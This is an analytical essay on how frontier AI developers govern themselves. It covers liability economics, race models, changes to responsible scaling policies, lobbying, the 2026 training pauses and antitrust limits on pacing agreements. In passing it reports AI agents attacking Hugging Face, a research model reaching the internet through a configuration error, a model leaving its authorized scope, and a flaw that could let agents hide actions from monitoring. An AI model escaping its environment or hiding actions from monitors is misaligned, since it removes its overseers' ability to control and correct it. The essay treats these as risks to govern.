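Governments can punish a company for keeping its own rules. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to remove its policy's bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons for the Pentagon. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), which tracks changes to company policies. Anthropic kept the bans but risked losing work with the government and its contractors. A company that depended more on military sales might have removed them.

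The American government's export-control order of June 2026 affected customers abroad even more directly, since it cut off users whom Anthropic was willing to serve. A developer's reach therefore depends on its home government as well as its contracts, and foreign customers who rely on an American company's policy also rely on the American government not to interfere with it.

### Who gets a say in a worldwide rule?

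A teacher in Kenya may find that a chatbot refuses to discuss something her students need to know. A developer may also release a model that makes an epidemic there slightly more likely. She had no part in either decision and can't vote out the people who made them.

Political theory can make this objection more exact. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses six tests of legitimate authority, two of which apply here. The first is whether those in charge publicly justify their decisions with reasons that the people affected could reasonably accept. The second, non-domination, is whether those people can in practice challenge, review and override the decisions. Rost applied the tests to six arrangements, including developers' voluntary commitments, and found that the arrangements had trouble meeting these two more consistently than some of the others. He did all the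 ratings himself and presents the pattern as a hypothesis.

Anthropic's usage policy does reasonably well on public reasons, since the company publishes its rules and explains some of its reasoning. It does badly on non-domination. A customer can take a dispute to arbitration, but someone the customer's product harms is not a party to the contract. Nobody outside the company can change the policy on that person's behalf unless a government steps in.

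Defenders can reply that the alternative may be no common rule at all. Governments have struggled to agree on much weaker measures. Crum recounts that the United States and Britain declined to sign a general statement on AI at the Paris summit in February 2025, although China and every EU member supported it. The Brussels effect has a similar weakness, because Kenyans don't vote in European elections either. But European lawmakers at least answer to voters, and courts can review their laws.

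The reply is strongest for rules that nearly everyone would accept. Few people anywhere want strangers to be able to order the DNA of a deadly virus, so a private screening rule is probably better than waiting for a treaty. The reply is much weaker for sexual content or political speech, where countries disagree for their own reasons and may prefer different rules. Even for pathogens, it justifies companies in acting only until governments can agree. It doesn't justify resisting a public rule once one exists, or excluding foreign governments while companies write their own rules.

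### Google's plan for automatic recognition

Google proposes replacing each company's separate rules with an industry-funded American body. Once the body had verified a model in the United States, countries with reciprocity agreements would automatically treat the model as verified too. Google hopes the body could set the global benchmark.

This would save developers from repeating similar tests in many countries. Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, accepts that it could also save governments money and help those with few AI specialists. He objects that countries with little role in writing the standard would have to live with its priorities. A body focused on hacking and weapons might give little attention to a model's failures in local languages, or to a country's dependence on foreign cloud services.

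Allies with their own testers may also refuse. Nguyen and colleagues expect the EU, Britain, South Korea and Japan to be reluctant to let an American, industry-funded body decide international standards. They propose reserving seats on it for allied governments and public-interest groups from the start. A few seats would give allies a say, but might not give them much power if American companies and officials held the rest.

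Google's plan gives foreign regulators further reasons for caution. At first, auditors would mainly check whether a developer had followed its own framework. If recognition were automatic at that stage, Japan or Britain would have to accept an American company's rules because the company had followed them. Auditors would also send their final reports to the American body in confidence, after the developer had been given a chance to address the findings. Unless the agreements provided otherwise, a foreign government might have to recognize a result without seeing the evidence for it.

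Aviation regulators already rely heavily on one another's certificates, but they keep the right to stop recognizing them. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, China and the EU grounded the aircraft in March 2019 before the FAA did. The European regulator later did its own review before allowing the plane to fly again. Governments that joined Google's scheme would need a similar right to suspend recognition, and enough testers of their own to know when to use it.

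## Do companies' interests conflict with safety?

A government that accepts a developer's rules, at home or abroad, also trusts the developer's motives. Advocates of self-governance assume that those motives align closely enough with the public interest. Economists argue that, for catastrophic risks, this assumption can fail even when a company's managers are honest and well informed.

### Why a careful company can spend too little

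People outside the company bear much of the harm from a dangerous model. If an attacker uses one to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer most, and the developer loses only the business of angry customers and whatever a court orders it to pay. Economists call harm that falls on others an externality. Courts can shift it back to the company by awarding damages, but Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a company can't pay more than it owns. Once a possible harm exceeds the company's worth, an even larger harm gives it no more reason to be careful.

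Suppose a safeguard costs c and lowers the chance of a disaster by d. The disaster would do harm H, and the company is worth W. Then

society gains from the safeguard if c < d × H

the company gains from it only if c < d × (the smaller of H and W).

Take a $2 billion safeguard that cuts the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, and a company worth $1 trillion:

society's expected gain = 0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

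the company's expected gain = 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

The company declines the safeguard, although society would get back five times the cost. The company itself would recover the cost only if it were worth more than $2 trillion. The highest estimate of Anthropic's value before it sold shares to the public was $2 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

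The cap makes no difference to smaller accidents. If the disaster would do only $100 billion of harm, the safeguard would be worth $100 million both to society and to a company that had to pay full damages, and both should decline it. Similarly, Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thinks market forces already support liability for small risks and for accidents involving a company's own products, but do too little to discipline companies over catastrophes that harm outsiders. He also mentions a second cap, the hope of a government bailout. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has an interest in his proposed remedy, compulsory insurance.

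The calculation above assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose the chance of disaster is 0.5 percent without the safeguard and 0.4 percent with it, and a court would treat the safeguard as reasonable care. Without the safeguard, the company expects to lose 0.5 percent of $1 trillion, or $5 billion. With it, the company owes nothing even if the disaster happens, so spending $2 billion on it makes sense. Shavell found that negligence can keep a company careful at a lower level of wealth than strict liability can. But this works only if the company and the courts survive the disaster and judges can tell what reasonable care was. For frontier AI, judges would have to learn much of that from the developers.

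Companies also don't capture all the benefits they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators had captured only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations. A developer might therefore be too slow to release a model that would speed up medical research. So delays don't always benefit the public, but this doesn't give the company any more reason to pay for the $2 billion safeguard.

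### Money, shares and release dates

Many of the people who decide how much a developer spends on safety have money at stake. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares, gives an unusually detailed picture. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $2.7 billion a month. It also agreed to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all the capacity was available, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reported.

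Revenue was growing quickly, so Anthropic could probably afford the contract. But NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes from the filing that the company's income depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its computing costs are fixed. When Anthropic holds a model back, it loses sales and still owes its suppliers. It isn't desperate, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and took in more cash than it spent in the first half of the year.

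Staff who own shares lose money too if a delay lowers the company's value. OpenAI let current and former staff sell $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025. Shares can also discourage warnings. Under OpenAI's exit agreements, former employees who criticized the company risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped this term in May 2024 after the news site Vox reported it, and Altman apologized.

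The people who test a model usually work for executives who want to release it. This can affect safety even if no one falsifies a result. If a test is inconclusive, the tester can ask for another month or decide that the model probably hasn't crossed the threshold, and only asking for more time disrupts the launch plan. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI conceded that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners.

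### Who can overrule the executives?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to offset these pressures through unusual ownership structures. Each is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. In Delaware, where both are incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for getting that balance wrong, not the people a model might harm.

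Anthropic added a Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Its trustees own no Anthropic shares and can choose a growing number of the company's directors, eventually a majority. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, though, Anthropic's seven founders will largely run the company through a special class of share, and they and the employees together can overrule the trust. The trust would take control once enough founders had left. He also thought the trustees were better suited to ordinary corporate governance than to AI safety.

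The Los Angeles Times complained that public shareholders have no say in how Anthropic is run. That has a safety advantage, because investors can't vote out directors who delay a profitable model. But it also means that nobody outside the company can reliably stop the founders if they misjudge a risk.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit foundation still appoints its directors. The foundation kept about 26 percent of the company's shares under a restructuring in October 2025. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. OpenAI also agreed with Delaware's attorney general that directors would consider only the company's mission, not investors' returns, when deciding questions of safety and security.

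On paper, this committee has more direct power over releases than Anthropic's trust does. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sat on the foundation's board and attended the company's only as an observer. But most of the foundation's other directors sat on both boards, so they would be checking decisions they had helped make. The foundation was also to fund its charitable work from its stake in the company, worth about $130 billion at the time, and a long delay to a release could reduce that value.

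### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had already tried to use its power over the company once. On November 17, 2023, four of its six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The investors had no vote, as OpenAI's founders had intended.

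Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the sale in doubt. On November 21 the board agreed to take him back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats.

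Six months later, Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They had joined the board hoping OpenAI's structure could work, but now wanted governments to regulate frontier developers.

The crisis is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it first appears. Many employees trusted Altman, and the directors told them little about why they had fired him. A law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate found that the board acted because it no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety procedures, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. Nobody knows whether the staff would have rebelled if the directors had shown them evidence that a model was dangerous.

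The crisis shows that a board's legal power can have little effect if the staff and the main investor can move the work to another company. If the directors had tried to stop a dangerous model, the same people could have continued developing it at Microsoft. A regulator's order could also apply to Microsoft, so the staff could not avoid it by moving there. This seems a better argument for outside enforcement than the profit motive alone.

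### Lobbying before the draft bill

Companies also try to shape the rules outsiders might impose on them. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Its earlier record was mixed. In August 2024, California legislators amended a safety bill, SB 1047, so that the attorney general could no longer sue a developer for negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reported that Anthropic had suggested the change. The governor later vetoed the bill.

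Shavell's argument makes that amendment look like a serious loss. After a catastrophe, a developer may owe far more than it can pay, so a penalty imposed beforehand matters most when the danger is greatest. But Anthropic doesn't always lobby for weaker rules. In 2025 it backed California's SB 53, which allows fines, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that it has also disagreed with other big technology companies over a Massachusetts proposal to require independent evaluations every four months.

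### What Anthropic asked Congress for

The draft federal bill that Politico published on October 16, 2026, is the best evidence of what the company would accept in law. Under the bill, an imminent danger would count only if it exceeded a threshold of $1 billion or 50 casualties and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a danger to the Commerce Department.

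Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, noted that the federal judge hearing Commerce's request would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft bill did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

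A judge might also find it hard to call an unlikely disaster imminent. In the earlier example, a one-in-1,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster has an expected cost of $10 billion, ten times the draft's damage threshold. Yet Commerce could lose the case because the disaster probably wouldn't happen. The outcome would depend largely on how courts read the wording, but a bill meant for catastrophic risks should explicitly address small chances of enormous harm.

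Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July. It differs in three ways that favor developers:

- Evaluators could certify themselves, with no license and no government standards. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected them to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price, the usual worry when companies choose and pay their own auditors.
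- Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.
- State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk, and no federal agency except Commerce could do so.

Calvin thought Anthropic's draft bill might protect the public less than existing law does. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Bullock calling it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered, with better access for auditors than the FRONTIER Act. Sacks, by contrast, warned that a lower threshold for counting a model as frontier could burden much of Silicon Valley, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026).

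Cimino defended the draft in the statement on Mowshowitz's site, thezvi. He wrote that congressional offices had asked to see Anthropic's June ideas as legislation, and that the company had taken the damage thresholds from California law. He argued that officials could abuse a power to halt models, so courts should apply a meaningful standard. The draft also went beyond the June framework in places, for instance by letting a court stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally. He promised to reconsider the thresholds, look for ways to stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators, and make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators.

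Commercial self-interest could explain the weak blocking power, but so could fear of the executive branch after the June order and the Pentagon's blacklisting. Bullock thought that someone who took safety seriously might still limit powers that a hostile president could misuse. That is a fair point about emergency orders, but it explains much less about why evaluators should need no license, since licensing them wouldn't let a president switch off a model.

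Amodei took a stronger position in an essay on November 30. He proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, a power to block training as well as release, and federal rules that states could exceed, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Companies that complied would remain liable for harm. The proposal answers several of the critics' main objections, though it is an outline and not a revised bill. Some still found it too weak. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

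### What pulls companies toward safety

Developers have their own reasons to be careful, one of which is reputation. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Nuclear power companies share a reputation in much the same way. A shared reputation gives each developer a reason to want its rivals to be safe, but it also means that each developer bears only part of the damage from its own mistakes.

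Customers can punish a developer whose models leak their data or delete their files, but they have less reason to pay more for a safeguard that protects strangers from a pathogen. Customer pressure is therefore most useful against the ordinary failures that companies already have good reasons to prevent.

Staff can push a company toward caution because they are hard to replace. In 2018, after thousands of employees objected, Google decided not to renew a contract to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon. At OpenAI in 2023, however, staff defeated the board by threatening to leave. Their influence helps safety only when enough of them want the safer choice and know what the company is doing.

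The founders' stated motives also deserve some weight. Anthropic's founders say they started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers, and Amodei has written that all seven pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (The National, 2026) reported that Amodei said in November that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security, although no incident had forced it to. A company that cared only about quarterly revenue would be unlikely to do that.

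But a sincere founder can still misjudge a risk. If he believes the world is safer with his company in the lead, he has a reason to release models that keep it there, even if he plans to give the money away. Amodei himself argued in June 2025 that companies might become less willing to disclose their safety practices as models grew more powerful, and that laws might be needed to give them an incentive to do so, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*.

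Anthropic also wants the law to be stricter than its own voluntary plan. InfoCom reported that the company planned to try a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones, while Amodei wanted Congress to require 60 to 90 days. The gap may reflect competition rather than hypocrisy, because a company that waits alone gives its rivals time to catch up. But it suggests that good intentions achieve less without a rule that binds every company.

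### Governments have conflicts too

Officials who restrain developers may also want things from them. The Pentagon wants military uses of the models whose dangers the government is supposed to judge. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Trump's policies aim to sustain an AI boom that technology executives credit with driving the economy. Politicians also depend on donors. Meta put $65 million into political spending before the 2026 midterm elections and later withdrew $25 million of it, according to a report thezvi quoted.

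Politicians' losses are similarly capped. The worst that most of them can expect after a disaster is to lose office, while an economic boom helps them at the next election. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider regulation by informal presidential pressure less transparent, accountable and stable than regulation by statute.

Anthropic was therefore right to want a judge between itself and the Commerce Department. Congress could keep the judge but also license the evaluators and tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving a model in use as well as the harm of halting it.

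## Does competition make companies relax their own rules?

A developer that wants to be careful may fear that a careless rival will overtake it. Researchers worked out how this fear could erode safety long before frontier AI was a business, and developers have since written the fear into their own policies.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled n teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

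A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, which the paper calls enmity, measures how much the team minds losing. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e / μ. But it would have won one race in n anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

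s = μ / (e × n), or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

This is the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. With two bitter rivals (e = 1) and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. The paper's formulas for this and two other cases give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Capability range (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
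|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues find that more rivals usually make an AI race more dangerous, as does more enmity between them. A wider range of capability makes the race safer, because a team gains little by skimping on safety when skill decides the winner. Surprisingly, knowledge of rivals' progress raises the risk, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can also prevent the trust that agreements need. Regulators therefore have a reason to let evaluators see each developer's progress without revealing it to competitors.

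The model has one race and one winner, but real developers release new AI systems every few months, and the runner-up keeps many customers. The model also gives every team a payoff of zero after a disaster, which, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, assumes that a disaster hurts them all equally. Nobody in the model can punish a team for taking risks.

### How a penalty changes the choice

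A simpler example with two companies shows what punishment could do. Each company can be careful or fast, and the table gives one company's payoff:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 50 | 0 |
| Company is fast | 60 | 10 |

The company does better by being fast, whatever its rival does. It gets 60 instead of 50 if the rival is careful, and 10 instead of 0 if the rival is fast. The rival reasons the same way, so both are fast and get 10 each, although they could have had 50 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

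Now suppose that a fast company always pays a penalty of 15. Being fast then earns 45 against a careful rival and −5 against a fast one, while being careful earns 50 and 0, so being careful is better in both cases. Both companies earn 50, and neither ever pays the penalty. Any certain penalty above 10 would work. But weaker checking requires a larger penalty. If inspectors catch only half of the fast companies, a penalty of 15 costs a fast company 7.5 on average, so the penalty would have to exceed 20.

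Companies might also police each other if they play repeatedly. Suppose each company is careful until the other is fast, and is then fast in every later round. A company that breaks this truce gains 10 once and loses 40 in every later round, so the truce holds if each company values each round at more than a fifth of the one before. An ordinary business could easily meet that condition. The truce fails if a company can hide that it is being fast, or if it expects the next model to give it a lead that no rival can close.

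The payoffs so far leave out the harm from a catastrophe, which would hit the careful company too. Suppose both companies lose a further amount L on average if either is fast. Against a fast rival, being fast is still better by 10, however large L is. Against a careful rival, being careful is better if L is above 10. A company should therefore be careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is more than 10/L, which is one in four if L is 40.

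Researchers disagree about which version fits the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), being first is so valuable that players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the race, arguing that advocates of racing overestimate the prize and forget that racing makes opponents race too. A company's choice depends heavily on how much of the loss it expects to bear itself.

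Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identified five conditions that make cooperation more likely. Each corresponds to something in the example:

- High trust: each company expects the other to be careful.
- Shared upside: both do well if both are careful (the 50).
- Low exposure: a careful company loses little if its rival is fast (the 0 would be closer to 10).
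- Low advantage: a fast company gains little over a careful rival (the 60 would be closer to 50).
- Shared downside: both do badly if both are fast (the 10 would be lower).

Whether companies relax their rules depends partly on what they believe about each other, and beliefs are easier to change than laws. Askell and colleagues wanted to correct the mistaken idea that developers' interests conflict more than they do, and to make sure each developer knew that the others understood the dangers too. But developers will keep believing that their rivals are careful only if it's true, so someone has to check whether they are.

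### Rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

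The conditions make the clause less alarming than it sounds, and a promise to announce any change is useful. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met the conditions. If every developer promised only to stay somewhat safer than its most careless competitor, that competitor would in effect set the standard for all of them.

Anthropic's policy changed more. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the versions in force from 2023 committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. That commitment applied whatever other companies did. The February 2026 rewrite replaced it with promises that depend on Anthropic's competitors. The July text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), sets out three cases. In the first two, "highly capable" means roughly that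 a model can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | It will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if necessary |
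| One competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | It will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay |

The table doesn't cover the case where a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic most. In April, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table doesn't cover, which leaves it free to pause but doesn't require it to.

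Anthropic also separated what it thinks the industry should do from what it will do alone, and the two sometimes differ widely. For a model that could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that the developer be able to show that even well-funded attackers could not reliably jailbreak or steal it. For itself, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as those it already uses against less skilled attackers, extended to more kinds of use, along with policy recommendations for governments.

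Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. The American government had moved slowly on safety. Some of the safeguards Anthropic would eventually need might be impossible for one company to achieve. A RAND report had described the highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible". Anthropic also raised competition in the policy itself, warning that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME more bluntly that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Futurism).

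Competition was the main reason Anthropic relaxed its rule, though not the only one. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to stop if it could not meet a security standard, and only fear of rivals explains why stopping seemed worse than continuing. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it relaxed the rule before any rival forced it to. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the critic Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. In Anthropic's defense, a company that expects to abandon a promise under pressure does better to say so in advance. But rivals can now see that Anthropic may keep going if they do, which gives them less reason to stop.

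### The pauses of 2026

Within months, both companies slowed down anyway. In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on models it meant to release. It did so after its agents attacked Hugging Face and early evidence suggested its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" cyber threshold in OpenAI's framework. It kept its largest planned training run on hold longer, until August 28, according to its own post *Path to Astra* (2026).

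OpenAI put a major training run on hold over cyber risks, and meeting the new security standards caused "significant costs and delays to frontier research", while extra monitoring added an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed for the activity it covered, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, told reporters that staff could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

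OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. This time, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and then fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on October 1, less than two weeks after the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

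OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI kept developing the line, and by December AISI was testing a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic also had incidents. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Amodei later attributed some of the incidents to faulty training environments that the company had failed to filter out. Anthropic's six-week training delay in November did not follow such an incident.

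Limited releases are harder to interpret as sacrifices. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing, a consortium that uses it to look for security weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The restriction kept a powerful hacking tool from most attackers and cost Anthropic sales, but it also gave selected partners something their competitors could not buy.

These decisions refute the claim that no frontier developer will ever slow down alone. But most of them followed a failure in the company's own systems, when carrying on would have risked further break-ins, lawsuits and the loss of its own secrets. The pauses were also short. OpenAI's lasted two weeks, while Amodei has argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. No developer has yet held back for many months while a less careful rival caught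 up, so the hardest prediction of the race model remains untested.

### Can companies race to be safer?

Anthropic has long hoped that competition would improve safety, a process it calls a race to the top. Frontier safety frameworks spread after Anthropic's first policy, which is some evidence for this. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes a November essay in which Amodei describes also using recruitment for this purpose. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says other companies then almost always become more interested in the practice.

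The race to the top should work best for practices that demand little of a developer relative to the talent or customers they attract. A developer can publish a framework without delaying any model. It is much less likely to copy a six-month pause in order to hire a few engineers. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic is also racing toward more powerful AI, which encourages others to do the same. Amodei concedes that a company could set a good example from second place, so the race to the top doesn't by itself justify trying to be first.

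### Why developers want to coordinate

If developers fear pausing alone, they could agree to pause together. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Such a body can build trust, but it cannot fine a member that goes too fast.

Some employees of AI companies called for a slowdown in a letter in July 2026. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic and warned that the industry was gambling with people's lives.

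Days later, on September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He had two main reasons. AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and the attack on Hugging Face suggested what a stronger group of misaligned agents might do. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer would admit independent evaluators, with access much like that of its own staff.
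2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, possibly including a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Evaluators from a group such as METR would get desks, badges, company computers and direct access to employees, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). They could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, though the company could remove sensitive details, but not findings it disliked. Infobae objected that this would let others watch Anthropic without making it slow down. That is true, but in the two-company example a truce lasts only if each side can see what the other is doing, so having evaluators inside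 would make the second step more feasible.

There is early evidence that outside reviewers find vulnerabilities. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported that their pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems had found several new ones, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

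Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and promised to let evaluators in too. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither man had endorsed the whole plan. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Hassabis backed a variation of the plan within hours.

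### The antitrust problem

The second step may be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to release better products more slowly looks a lot like one. In *AI Pacing Agreements*, the American law firm Holland & Knight warned that courts could treat such a pact as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. A 1984 law reduces the damages some registered research ventures could face, but the firm thought existing exemptions gave only partial protection.

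Good intentions are a weak defense under competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that the ban kept buildings safe, but the Court would not accept that competition itself was the danger. European regulators have reason to be suspicious too, because companies allowed to meet to agree on stronger safety measures can also use the meeting to agree on weaker ones. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, a case Loupia (2026) recalls in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*.

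There is little official guidance on how competitors may cooperate. *The "Safety" Cartel*, by aicentral, reports that American regulators withdrew their guidelines in December 2024, asked for comments on a replacement in early 2026 and had not issued one by the summer. It also cites an argument that Project Glasswing's exclusive access might break the Sherman Act.

The first legal challenge came within ten days of Amodei's essay. The plaintiffs claimed that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had coordinated to slow AI development, harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). American law lets competitors make the same decision independently, so the plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement. Essays and supportive posts may not be enough, but the suit gives company lawyers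 a reason to keep executives from meeting one another.

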